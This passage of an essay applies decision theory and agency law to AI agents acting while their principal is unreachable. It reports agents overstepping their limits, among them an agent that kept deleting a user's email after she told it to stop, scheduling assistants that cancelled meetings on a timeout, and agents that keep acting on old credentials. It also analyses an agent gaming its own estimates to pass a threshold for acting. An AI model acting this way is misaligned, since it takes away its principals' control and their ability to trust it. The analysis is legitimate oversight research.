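Keeping the choice open helps only if someone will know more later. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out what that knowledge is worth to a machine that is trying to serve a person but isn't sure what they want. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide. Let *U* be the act's value to the person, with switching off worth zero. A person who knows *U* and chooses sensibly will allow the act only if *U* is positive, so the value of deferring is

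E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks *U* could have either sign.

Suppose the repair firm can't come and the agent is considering the sale. It estimates a 70% chance that selling would leave the owner €10,000 better off than keeping the stock, and a 30% chance that it would leave them €15,000 worse off, perhaps because they have promised the fish to an important customer. Selling without asking is worth 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 15,000 = €2,500 on average. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10,000 = €7,000, because the owner would stop the bad sale. The owner's answer is therefore worth €4,500.

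Let *r* be the chance that the owner answers in time, and suppose that waiting costs €1,000 in spoiled fish. Asking and waiting is worth 4,500*r* − 1,000, which is a gain of €3,050 if *r* is 90% and a loss of €550 if it is 10%. When the owner is out of range, the agent gains nothing by waiting and still loses the fish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise point out that deferring to a person whose response has nothing to do with *U* is never better than the best the machine can do alone.

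When the owner can't be reached, the agent gains nothing by asking, but that doesn't give it permission to sell. The off-switch game doesn't represent permission, because it assumes a machine that already aims at the person's good and models only what that machine would choose.

Asking a less well-informed person can still be useful. If the accountant judges the sale correctly with probability *x*, whatever the right answer is, asking the accountant is worth 7,000*x* − 4,500(1 − *x*) euros. This exceeds €2,500 when *x* is above about 61%. At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

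The machine also has to be uncertain about *U* to have a reason to defer. If it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the machine learns about the person's preferences from what they communicate. When the person is imperfectly rational, the machine won't leave its off switch working unless it is uncertain. This is worrying for the owner of an overconfident agent, which will see little reason to ask even when the owner can be reached.

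Bias has a similar effect. If the importer's agent valued the sale at €16,000 more than the owner does, it would choose to sell in every case, and the owner's answer could only prevent the sale.

### Trusting an agent with some problems

An agent good enough to trust with anything might spare its owner all this, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, December 2025) shows how good such an agent would have to be. The paper distinguishes universal delegation, in which a principal would rather leave every possible decision to the agent, from context-specific delegation, which covers a limited set of problems.

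If the agent shares the principal's values, delegating every decision to it requires total trust, meaning that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal must come to expect at least *t* as well. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. The principal would have to agree with the agent's ranking of any two acts after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, and few principals could say they would do so with a purchasing agent.

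Context-specific delegation requires much less. In one of their examples, a forecaster says there is a 60% chance of rain whenever it is certain to rain and a 40% chance whenever it is certain not to. Someone who has no idea about the weather should let this forecaster decide which even-money bets on rain to accept, because it will get every one right. But they would still disagree with it about some other bets. For example, the forecaster would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, even when rain is certain.

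A better-informed agent can still make worse decisions than its principal would. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always does. Bob gets a clue about the contents, but he values every result either 4 too high or 3 too low. Over the twelve equally likely cases, leaving the choice to Bob earns Alice about 1.92 on average, because his distorted values lose her slightly more than his clue gains.

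Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, the decision problems it can get to. They give Alice access to three boxes, and Bob to the same three plus two that never lose. Alice and Bob reason identically and have the same values, but Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90. She could pay him any amount below 1.23 per box and still gain.

Widening an agent's reach can also make delegation worse. The importer's agent reads the firm's mail at all hours and can answer in seconds, so it may get a €25,000 offer that the owner at sea would never have seen. That helps if the agent judges such offers well, but an agent that is good at ordering fish and poor at valuing stock may then make bad decisions for the firm. The owner may do better by narrowing the agent's reach, for example by sending offers for the stock straight to the accountant, than by looking for a wiser agent.

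### When the agent does the sums

The agent supplies most of the numbers in these calculations. If it may order a repair whenever the alarm is more than 21% likely to be true, an agent that leans toward acting only has to estimate 22%, and it can do so without being dishonest. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that training and testing both reward agents for going ahead without the information or permission they need, which they call compliance bias. They cite a finding that some graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

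An error near the threshold costs little if the act is modest. If the true probability is 15% and the agent estimates 25%, the repair has an expected cost of €6,480, compared with €4,800 for waiting, so it wastes €1,680. Selling the stock on the same evidence would waste about €10,200. The errors also don't cancel out over time, because the agent acts only when its estimate is high, so overestimates will be overrepresented among the cases where it acts.

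The agent can therefore use its estimate of *q* to choose among permitted acts, but it cannot use that estimate, or its reading of the owner's wishes, to raise its own limit. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly want policies attached to particular tools to determine which actions are serious enough to need explicit approval, instead of leaving the model to guess from the wording of a request. In their preliminary test on 144 scenarios and seven model families, checks of this kind blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and scored between 75% and 92% for usability on authorized tasks.

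Under a fixed limit, an agent that is right about the repair still cannot pay for it, and the stock thaws. The owner can reduce this loss with a small allowance, say €1,000 to protect the stock, payable to any seller and enforced by the payment software. If an alarm is 50% likely to be true, buying dry ice instead of waiting saves an expected €10,500. Even if the agent is so biased that it wastes the whole allowance on every voyage without an alarm, the allowance saves more than it loses as long as such alarms occur on more than about 9% of voyages. If the agent wastes it on only one in ten voyages without an alarm, alarms on 1% of voyages are enough. A €6,000 allowance, large enough for the repair, would need alarms on about 42% of voyages to break even if the agent wasted it on every voyage without one.

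## What it means that the principal cannot be reached

The importer's owner expected to be at sea for ten days and said to expect silence, so the agent can infer very little from it until day ten. Suppose the agent has still heard nothing by day twelve. The ship may be late, or the owner may have lost their phone, had a stroke or died. The agent's inbox would look the same in each case, but these causes affect its authority differently.

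The importer's mandate expired at noon on day ten, so the agent can't place new orders under it, whatever has happened to the owner. This solves only part of the problem, because people give many instructions without an end date ("keep my subscriptions going"). For those, the reason for the silence matters.

The table below compares six situations. Its last column gives the nearest match in a scheme from Bucci and colleagues. Their draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation uses the term "subject agency state" for a person's current ability to direct the agents acting for them.

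| The principal is | Agent's authority under the Restatement | Subject agency state |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to answer | Continues | Normal |
| Away for a known time | Continues until any agreed end date | Temporarily unavailable |
| Silent without explanation | Continues until the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer want it to act | Unresponsive |
| Impaired but still giving instructions | Continues until the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has recognized it | Impaired |
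| Permanently incapacitated | Ends when the agent has notice, unless a written power provides otherwise | Permanently incapacitated |
| Dead | Ends when the agent has notice | None |

### When authority ends

Actual authority rests on the principal's continuing consent, which a dead person can't give. Courts therefore used to hold that authority ended at the moment of death, even if the agent could not have known of it, and some treated insanity the same way. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), English solicitors kept defending a lawsuit for a client who had become insane without their knowledge. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs because they had claimed an authority they no longer had.

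The modern American rules are less strict. Under section 3.07 of the Restatement, the principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.08, the principal's incapacity ends that authority only once the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. If the importer's owner is unconscious for two days after an operation, the agent keeps its authority.

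Under the Restatement, notice is broader than knowledge. A person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, or should know it to fulfill a duty to someone else. An agent therefore can't preserve its authority by leaving a letter from the hospital unopened.

Under Section 3.09, authority ends on an agreed date or when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer want it to act. The failure of the cold store ended authority for the Friday fish order in this second way. If the principal set no end date, courts generally infer a reasonable period based on the task. Authority to find a buyer for a house might last for months, while authority to buy today's catch would end by tomorrow.

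Silence can also count as a changed circumstance, but how much it matters depends on what is normal for that principal. If an owner who has answered every evening for three years goes quiet for two weeks, the agent should hesitate before buying anything perishable. The same silence means little if the owner usually writes once a month.

The effect of an owner's death also depends on whether the importer is a company. If the owner trades under their own name, they are the principal, and their death ends the agent's authority once the agent has notice of it. A company still exists after its owner dies, so authority that comes from the company can continue until the company dissolves or someone with the power to withdraw that authority does so. An AI agent may not know which kind of business it works for, so it would help to state this in the mandate.

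### Powers of attorney that survive incapacity

People often appoint an agent because they expect to become ill, but under the rule on incapacity, an ordinary power of attorney would stop working just when they needed it. In 1954 Virginia passed the first American law allowing durable powers of attorney, which continue after the principal loses capacity. Every state now allows them, and under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act a power is durable unless the document states otherwise.

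The Act is more lenient than the Restatement in two other ways. It protects an agent who acts in good faith without *actual* knowledge that the power has ended, even if the agent had reason to know. The power also doesn't lapse through age alone, so a document signed fifteen years ago can still be valid.

A principal can also write a power that takes effect only if they become incapacitated, often called a springing power. Besides people who can't understand information or make decisions, the Act's definition of incapacity covers anyone who can't manage their affairs because they are missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return. The principal can name the person who decides whether they are incapacitated. Otherwise, a doctor or psychologist decides whether they are impaired, and a lawyer, judge or government official decides whether they are missing, detained, or unable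 to return.

Under the Act, only a person can hold the power, so the importer's owner can't give it to software. The owner could give it to the accountant, who could then renew, change or cancel the AI agent's mandate. A durable power ends when the principal dies, and the executor or a court-appointed administrator takes over.

### Subject agency state

Most software has nothing like these rules. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) describes OAuth's consent process as the main way for people to delegate authority to consumer agents. The user has to be present to consent, but the resulting token can keep working after they fall ill. Bucci and colleagues point out that when software refreshes a token at 3 a.m., it doesn't renew the assignment that someone gave at 9 a.m. They use the term "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps acting on valid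 credentials after the purpose behind them has ended.

They propose checking the person's state whenever the agent acts and adjusting what the agent may do accordingly. In the normal state, the agent follows current instructions. When the person is temporarily unavailable, earlier instructions remain in force and the agent doesn't need to alert anyone. When the person seems impaired, the agent does only what they approved in advance for that state and defers any new instructions until they recover. When the person is unresponsive, authority passes to a representative they chose earlier. After a formal finding of permanent incapacity, that representative acts under a durable power of attorney or something similar, guided by wishes the person expressed beforehand.

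The importer's owner was "temporarily unavailable" on day four, which is reason enough to let routine orders continue. But that label describes only the owner's status, so the agent can't use it to decide what to do about a broken cold store. By day twelve the owner might count as unresponsive, and the accountant would take over, which is better than having the agent follow its last instructions indefinitely.

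The impaired state is the hardest to accept, because the law generally presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Software that stopped obeying someone because their messages looked odd would take away control that no court had removed. There are still good reasons for having an impaired state. If a man with early dementia suddenly tells his agent to send €20,000 to a stranger he met online, most families would want the software to wait.

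Software that holds new instructions when the principal seems impaired might also hold an order to stop. When Summer Yue's agent was deleting her email, she sent it "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals, which was presumably not how she usually wrote to it. Software that took this as a sign of impairment would have let the deletion continue. A safer version would hold only instructions that widen the agent's authority and immediately obey any that narrow it. A confused person could still do harm by cancelling their insurance, but they could always make the agent stop.

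The scheme also has no state for the owner's death. Its last state relies on a durable power of attorney, which ends when the owner dies. An agent that treated a dead owner as permanently incapacitated would therefore be taking orders from a representative who no longer had the right to give them.

### Who decides

Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to determine a person's state. They want the handover for an unresponsive person to happen without a human decision at the time, but require a qualified assessment before anyone treats the person as permanently incapacitated.

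None of the obvious candidates is ideal for deciding whether the principal can be reached. If the AI agent decides, it can change its own authority by changing its judgment about its owner's status. The company running the agent has the data, but it may earn money for as long as the account stays open. Relatives may know the person best, but they may also stand to inherit. Doctors are more neutral, but they are slow and won't examine everyone who fails to answer a few emails.

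If software acted on silence alone, it would often mistake a harmless absence for incapacity. Suppose that in any given week one user in 2,000 becomes seriously incapacitated and stays silent, while one in 50 goes quiet for three days for a harmless reason. If three days of silence triggered a handover, about 98% of handovers would be mistakes. Waiting three weeks would lower that to about 29% if only one user in 5,000 stayed quiet that long for a harmless reason, but nobody would look after the incapacitated users' affairs in the meantime. Bucci and colleagues report that working systems can already infer a person's state from their behavior in real time, but give no error rates.

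More data would reduce the errors but also reduce privacy. The draft proposes continuously evaluating people's presence, responsiveness and usual behavior. To notice that someone has changed, software needs a record of what they were like before, such as when they wake up and how coherently they write. The draft also suggests sharing the result through standards that online services use to warn one another about changes to an account. A list of people who have recently become confused would be useful to a fraudster, but services don't need to know the reason for a change. The importer's bank could learn that the accountant now approves payments without learning that the owner has had a stroke.

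Google has offered a cruder solution since 2013. Its Inactive Account Manager lets users choose how many months of inactivity should pass before Google contacts people they have named, and Google tries to reach the user first. This requires no diagnosis, and users who want fewer false alarms can choose a longer wait. The shortest wait is three months, which is far too long for a cold store, but an agent's owner could set a wait of days. The software would report the owner's inactivity, and a person the owner trusts would decide what it means. This is close to what the Uniform Act already allows for springing powers.

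### Renewals after death

Consider a retired teacher who tells an AI agent to keep her subscriptions going. On the first of each month, it spends €135 renewing her gym pass, newspaper, streaming service, photo storage and home insurance. She dies on March 3. On March 12, a cousin writes to her address to ask the family about the funeral, and the agent files the message under "personal." It renews everything seven more times, for a total of €945, before her son finds the charges in October.

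Under the old rule, an agent in this position had no authority to make any of the payments. Under section 3.07, its authority depends on notice, and the cousin's message gave it reason to know before the first payment on April 1. The Uniform Act's test of actual knowledge is harder to apply to software, but a human assistant who had read and filed that message could not credibly deny knowing.

Without the message, section 3.09 would still catch up with the agent eventually. She stopped using the gym, opening the newspaper and answering her mail. In April this could have meant a holiday. By August, a reasonable assistant would have stopped buying gym passes for her, or at least telephoned. (If the gym had renewed her membership itself under a contract she signed, her estate might owe the money until someone cancelled, whatever the agent's authority.)

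In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, from shutting it down, which ends its operation. The teacher could revoke her agent's mandate, and the company running it may have been able to shut it down, so her death ended the mandate but left the software running. Ferreira classes an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it. By that definition, the teacher's agent became autonomous when she died, even though its code hadn't changed, and its current owner became responsible for it.

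Stopping everything in March would also have been a mistake. The gym, newspaper and streaming payments wasted €630, but the other €315 kept an empty house insured and the family's photographs online. Her son would probably have paid for both.

A regular check-in would have reduced the waste. Suppose the agent had asked the teacher to confirm the arrangement every 90 days, and she last did so on February 1. Her confirmation would have expired on May 2, after two payments totaling €270. The agent could then have asked her son what to keep, instead of cancelling the insurance when she might be alive and have simply missed an email. In return, the teacher would have had to answer about four messages a year.

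### When no answer comes

An agent that gets no answer to a question can act without one. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California began using software assistants to reschedule their meetings, and an early version acted on its own if its user didn't reply in time. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe describe the results in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). After one timeout, Pynadath's assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another, Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

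Other systems treat silence as a refusal. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that denies or defers any action it can't authorize. It did so in all 200 tests involving a timeout or a kill switch. The tests ran on a single computer and show that the block works, but not whether the blocked actions should have gone ahead.

Deferring an action suspends it until someone answers, and a late answer can be dangerous. An owner who comes ashore on day ten and approves a €4,500 order from day four may be buying fish for a store that no longer works. Faramesh ties each approval to one action, the rules in force and a snapshot of the system's state, and the approval fails if it no longer matches them. The owner then has to decide again based on the current facts.

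The agent can also pass the question to a substitute, but this works only if the substitute can make the decision. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that escalation fails when the person lacks the context, time or expertise. If the accountant gets a message at midnight asking for approval of "compressor replacement, €6,000," they will probably refuse it or approve it blindly. The agent should also send the temperature readings, the alternatives and the time left before the stock is lost.

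Mirsky and colleagues recommend drawing on the research that followed the failures in California. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe replaced the fixed timeout with a planned sequence, in which an assistant might ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting a few minutes to give the user more time to reply, and then decide. The plan balanced how well each possible decision-maker would decide against the harm from delay.

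If nobody can answer and the agent's authority is running out, it can shut down in an orderly way. This takes longer than stopping at once, because some tasks are worse half done than never started. An agent that cancels a flight and stops before rebooking it, for example, leaves its owner without a seat. The importer's agent should avoid starting anything on day nine that it can't finish by noon on day ten, and should leave the accountant a list of unpaid invoices and deliveries still in transit.

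### Denial as the default

Bucci and colleagues argue that software should refuse an action unless it can establish that the agent still has authority for it. They allow exceptions in cases such as emergency access, where refusing would do more harm than continuing, but only if someone has designed and justified the exception in advance.

The default for silence also affects when an agent asks for approval. If silence counts as consent, the easiest way to get approval is to ask while the owner is asleep. Training that rewards finished tasks could favor agents that happen to ask at such times, even if they aren't scheming. If silence counts as refusal, the agent does better by asking early, while the owner can still answer. Owners can also correct a refusal more easily than an unauthorized action. They can see which orders were blocked and widen the mandate next time, whereas an unauthorized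 payment may be hard to spot among the authorized ones.

Treating silence as refusal can do a lot of harm. It would have blocked half of the actions that people needed in Yan's experiment, and it would block the importer's dry ice while the stock thawed.

It isn't always clear what "denial" means. Refusing to buy a gym pass leaves things as they were, but refusing to renew an insurance policy takes away cover that a house already had. The same goes for the cold store's electricity contract. When the principal is silent, a better default would be for the agent to make no new commitments and keep existing protections running for a limited time. The owner has to list those protections before leaving, since an agent that draws up the list itself could call almost any payment protective. What an agent may do to prevent a loss that the list doesn't cover is a question for the law on emergency authority.

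### Developers' published guidance

AI developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave when working alone. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the behaviors that make Claude models annoying and less useful. It separately lists taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm among the things Claude shouldn't do even if asked.

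Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to put the question to someone or making choices that are clear and reversible, and do other work in the meantime. A pause is most likely to be worth the time when the next action is destructive. If nobody seems to know that a process is still running, Claude can bring it to an orderly close. This would suit the teacher's agent well, if it noticed that she had gone. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may not always behave as the document intends.

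OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which gained principles for agents in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an assistant may act only within the limits on actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should prefer reversible approaches, and minimize and disclose actions that it can't reverse. The notes on later updates, most recently in August 2026, don't list any change to these principles.

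The agreed scope is stricter than Anthropic's guidance about the dry ice, which is easy to justify as keeping options open but falls outside what the importer's owner agreed to. An agreed scope is also more useful when the owner never comes back. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) calls for each scope to include a time or condition at which the assistant must stop unless someone renews the scope. Such a limit would have ended the teacher's gym passes without anyone having to work out whether she was ill, dead or just slow to answer her mail.

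## Emergency authority

Emergency authority is extra permission to prevent a serious loss when something unforeseen happens and the agent has no practical way to consult the principal. Without it, the importer's agent has no permission to spend €6,000 on a repair or sell the stock when it has to choose. Courts developed the rules for ships' masters, merchants' representatives and railway companies, and English judges in particular have kept them narrow.

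### The American rule

The fullest American statement of emergency authority is section 47 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, published in 1958. It applies when an agent meets an unforeseen situation that its instructions do not cover and communicating with the principal is impracticable. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, the agent may do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge.

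A law textbook from Lumen Learning describes a wartime case, *G. H. Mumm Champagne v. Eastern Wine Corp.* (1943). A French champagne producer had licensed an American importer to market its wine. Their contract required the importer to report trademark infringements and recommend a response, but didn't authorize a lawsuit. When Eastern Wine Corporation began selling champagne with the producer's diagonal red stripe on the bottle, France was under German occupation and the importer couldn't reach its principal. A federal court in New York let the importer sue anyway because legal action was "essential to the preservation of the principal's property."

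The Restatement (Third) has no separate section on emergencies. Under its section 2.02, authority already depends on the circumstances when the agent acts, including any emergency. This approach is tidier, but the earlier section 47 is probably more useful to someone designing an AI agent because it breaks the question into parts that software or a reviewer can check.

Section 47 fills gaps in instructions, but it is less clear that it can override a limit. If the importer's owner set a limit of €5,000 per order while thinking only about fish, the instructions arguably don't cover a broken cold store. They do cover one if the owner wrote "€5,000, whatever happens."

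California and Montana go further. Section 2320 of the California Civil Code gives an agent "power to disobey instructions" in dealing with the subject of the agency when disobeying is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. The Montana Code Annotated (2023) has almost the same wording and traces it to California and to the Field Code, a nineteenth-century draft for New York. Neither statute requires the situation to be unforeseen or the loss to be substantial. The main limit is therefore the requirement that disobeying be clearly in the principal's interest, and a gamble that is only slightly favorable shouldn't meet it.

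An agent may even have a duty to depart from its orders. In a case tried in 1839, a ship's orders were to sell all its flour in South America. The supercargo, who represented the owner on board, could have sold the last of it there only at an enormous loss, and it would probably have spoiled on the way home. He took it to Batavia, now Jakarta, and had it sold there. Writing home for orders was hardly practical, since a later letter about the same sale took about five months to reach Boston. Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice presiding over the trial, told the jury that if literal obedience would destroy the owner's interests, the supercargo had to do his best to prevent a total loss, and that his acts would bind the owner if they were honest and reasonable.

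Much smaller stakes can be enough for emergency authority. In *Bartlett v. Sparkman* (1888), a man whose wife was ill sent his brother to fetch a Dr. McCowen. The brother couldn't get McCowen and hired Dr. Bartlett, who made the journey, learned that the trouble was over and sued for his $10 fee. The Supreme Court of Missouri sent the case back for a jury to decide. It reasoned that the errand was to get a doctor, and that without authority to hire a different one, the brother would have had to ride fourteen miles back for new instructions. The importer's agent could make a similar argument for buying dry ice from a firm that isn't on its list of suppliers, although its task was to buy fish, not to save it from spoiling.

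The extra authority lasts only as long as the danger. Putney's *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency* states this as a general rule, and the Arkansas courts (1923) applied it strictly. When the employer is far away, a foreman may be able to get help for an injured worker at the employer's expense, but the court held that this rule didn't let a foreman hire an undertaker for a worker who had died.

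### Agency of necessity in English law

English lawyers call emergency authority "agency of necessity". According to shipinspection.eu, Justice Clarke gave four conditions in *The Pa Mar* (1999) for a ship's master to sign a salvage contract on behalf of the cargo's owners. The ship must need the help, it must not be reasonably practicable to get the owners' instructions, the master must act in good faith in the interests of the cargo, and the contract must be a reasonable one to make. Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency* adds that, for the doctrine in general, the owner must have entrusted the property to the person who acts.

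Judges have been strict because the doctrine puts people in debt without their consent. In 1886 Lord Justice Bowen said that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs" (quoted in Vollans's *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*).

The exception for ships dates back at least to *The Gratitudine* (1801). A master bound from Trieste to London put into Lisbon for repairs he couldn't pay for. He borrowed the money on a bottomry bond, a loan the lender loses if the ship never arrives, and pledged the cargo as well as the ship. Sir William Scott, the Admiralty judge, upheld the pledge against the cargo's owners, although they had never agreed to it.

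Masters lost some of this freedom as letters and then telegrams got faster. The Court of Appeal recounted this history in *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), better known as *The Choko Star*. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), the Privy Council refused to uphold a pledge of cargo because the master could have sent letters between Sweden and England during the repairs. In *Cargo ex Hamburg* (1863), it explained that a master becomes the cargo owners' agent only because they "have no means of expressing their wishes." If he can expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient with reference to the circumstances," he must ask, or at least try to.

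*The Choko Star* tested whether that was still the law. The ship ran aground in Argentina's Paraná River in May 1986 with a cargo of soya beans and sunseeds. Three days later her master signed a standard salvage contract with a European firm in the names of both the shipowner and the cargo owners. The cargo owners complained that the salvors had no men or equipment in Argentina and that local tugs would have been enough. They accepted that they would have owed something for the rescue in any case, but denied that the master could commit them to this contract.

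The salvors argued that a master could sign for the cargo on reasonable terms even if the cargo owners' representative was on board and available to ask. The trial judge agreed that the master had implied authority. The Court of Appeal allowed the cargo owners' appeal, as *Pravo zapovjednika da zaključi ugovor o spašavanju u ime vlasnika tereta* (1991), a Croatian note on the case, records. Without necessity, the master had no authority to bind them. (Vollans cites the case for the trial judge's view, which did not survive the appeal.)

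*Salvaging the Law of Agency*, a comment on the decision, called it a victory for legal principle over commercial practicality. The practical difficulty is that a ship may carry goods for hundreds of owners, and the master can't telephone them all in time. Vollans points out that a third party, such as the salvor, can rely on agency of necessity only if every condition is met, but usually can't check the conditions or take the agent's word that they are met.

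The 1989 Salvage Convention, which has had the force of law in Britain since 1995, replaced this inquiry with a fixed rule. Conventus Law quotes Article 6, which gives the master authority to make salvage contracts for the shipowner, and gives both the master and the shipowner authority to make them for the owners of property on board. Nobody has to prove necessity or a failed attempt to make contact. Under Article 7, however, a court can annul or change a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are unfair.

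### Tomatoes, furs and a horse

On land, agents have often failed the test. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather delayed the ship, a strike then held up unloading at Weymouth, and some of the tomatoes began to rot. The company sold them locally without asking their owner. The court made it pay damages because it could have contacted him. Selling may well have been sensible, but the owner lost the chance to choose something else, such as collecting the tomatoes himself.

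In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924), by contrast, contact really was impossible. A fur dealer in Bucharest had bought skins from a London firm, and the German occupation of Romania cut him off. The firm resold the skins in 1917 and 1918. Justice McCardie held that it had no right to, because the lost contact did not make a sale necessary. Furs keep well in cold storage, and these were rising in value. He also found that the firm had not acted in good faith.

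*Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874) is harder to classify. A horse arrived at a station with nobody to meet it, so the stationmaster sent it to a stable, and the railway company later recovered the stable's charges from the owner. Thomson Reuters says the case met all the conditions for agency of necessity. But the owner soon knew where his horse was, and most of the bill built up while he and the company argued about who should pay. The decision makes more sense as a rule about reimbursing someone who looks after another person's property.

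In *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), the House of Lords separated the two ideas. The *Winson* ran aground in the South China Sea with a cargo of American wheat for India. Salvors took 15,429 tonnes of it to Manila and paid to store it under cover, since it would have deteriorated quickly in the open. The wheat's owner knew this but gave no instructions, and later refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs.

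The salvors won, according to *China Pacific S.A. v. Food Corporation of India (The Winson)* in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter. Lord Diplock said that a person looking after someone else's goods can recover reasonable expenses without proving that the owner was out of reach. It is enough that the owner knew the situation and gave no instructions. Lord Diplock kept the stricter conditions for cases where an agent binds the owner to a contract with someone else.

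The stricter conditions are the relevant ones for most AI agents, because these agents spend their principals' money and sign in their principals' names. The lenient rule could still matter if the importer rented space in a warehouse and the warehouse company's AI agent moved the fish to a working freezer. *The Winson* would then support the company's claim for its expenses.

### Managing affairs without a mandate

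Civil-law countries, whose law descends largely from Roman law, are more favorable to people who manage another person's affairs without a mandate. Their doctrine of *negotiorum gestio* covers, for example, a neighbor who repairs the storm-damaged roof of a family on holiday. Under sections 677 to 683 of the German Civil Code, the neighbor must act in the family's interest and according to their actual or presumed wishes, notify them as soon as practicable, and wait for their decision unless delay would be dangerous. If the repair fits their interest and wishes, the family must reimburse the neighbor for the cost.

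A rescuer averting imminent danger is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. But someone who should have realized that the family didn't want the work is liable for any damage it causes, even if they did it carefully. French law also requires whoever takes over another person's affairs to continue until the owner can deal with them, so a neighbor who has removed half the tiles can't abandon the job before then.

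These rules are for people with no instructions on the matter. Section 665 of the German code is a closer fit for an agent that has instructions. The agent may depart from them if it can assume, in the circumstances, that a principal who knew the facts would approve. It must again give notice first and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous.

German law therefore gives more weight to the principal's wishes than the California statute, which refers only to the principal's interest. Wishes and interest usually coincide, but they might conflict if the only buyer for the importer's stock were a competitor the owner had refused to deal with for years. Selling might be in the firm's financial interest, yet an agent that had read the owner's emails could not assume the owner would approve.

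### The repair and the sale

An AI agent is not an agent in law, so courts don't have to apply any of these rules to it. The conditions are still a good test of what a human purchasing manager could have done in its place. Suppose the cold store fails at 11 p.m. on day four, under the mandate that lets the accountant approve up to €10,000.

The agent has emergency authority over the stock only if the stock is its responsibility. Section 47 refers to interests in the agent's charge, California's statute to the subject of the agency, and Thomson Reuters to entrusted property. The importer's agent buys fish, and being able to read a temperature sensor doesn't put the cold store in its care. The mandate's purpose supports the agent's authority, because the agent is supposed to keep the firm supplied so that it can fill customers' orders. Saving the stock serves that purpose, but selling all of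 it to one buyer leaves nothing for the other customers.

Necessity depends on the alternatives. Suppose the stock will stay frozen for another six hours, the repair takes four hours and dry ice takes one hour to arrive. If the repair were the only way to save the stock, the agent would have to order it by 1 a.m. Since the ice is available, the repair can wait until the accountant wakes up, and only the €900 purchase is necessary that night. The sale isn't necessary unless both the ice and the repair are unavailable. Vollans argues that the strict test of necessity does more than modern communications to keep the doctrine from spreading. In this case the test rules out the repair and the sale, the two expensive acts, whether or not anyone could have been reached.

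The agent should still call the accountant, who can be woken, and a €40,000 loss justifies a phone call at midnight. If the accountant answers, they can approve the repair or the ice, and the agent doesn't need emergency authority for either. They can't approve the €25,000 sale, so the agent would have to try the owner, perhaps through the shipping company. Someone at sea today is rarely as isolated as a merchant waiting for news from Batavia. On the *Hamburg* reasoning, the agent should wait for an answer during the hours before the ice becomes urgent. It can also ask the ice firm to hold a delivery slot in the meantime.

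Good faith is hard to apply to software, but a reviewer can ask whether the agent would have made the same choice if only its principal stood to benefit. If a hidden instruction steered the agent toward a repair firm that pays the developer a commission, the repair looks less like an attempt to protect the principal. So does a sale to a buyer with ties to the developer.

Finally, the act must be reasonable. The repair is probably reasonable once a second thermometer has confirmed the fault and the agent has looked for a cheaper quote. The sale is much more doubtful, because the price is €15,000 below the stock's value and the only bidder may have guessed why the importer is selling.

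Section 189 of the Indian Contract Act lets an agent in an emergency do whatever a person of ordinary prudence would do to protect their own property from loss. In one of its illustrations, an agent for sale may have goods repaired. In another, an agent in Calcutta who was told to send provisions to Cuttack may sell them in Calcutta if they would spoil on the journey. *Extent Of Agent's Authority*, from an old treatise on contracts, similarly excuses an agent who sells perishable goods for less than the principal ordered to prevent a greater loss. A human manager who sold the stock before it thawed would have a good case if nobody answered and no ice or repair firm was available.

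If the repair were possible and the ice were not, there would be a good case for the repair too. The remaining objection would be the spending limit, and under section 47 the answer depends on whether the owner meant the limit to apply even to a breakdown. In California, the agent could disobey the limit if the repair was clearly in the firm's interest. With two thermometers showing a failure, it very likely would be.

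### The PocketOS deletion

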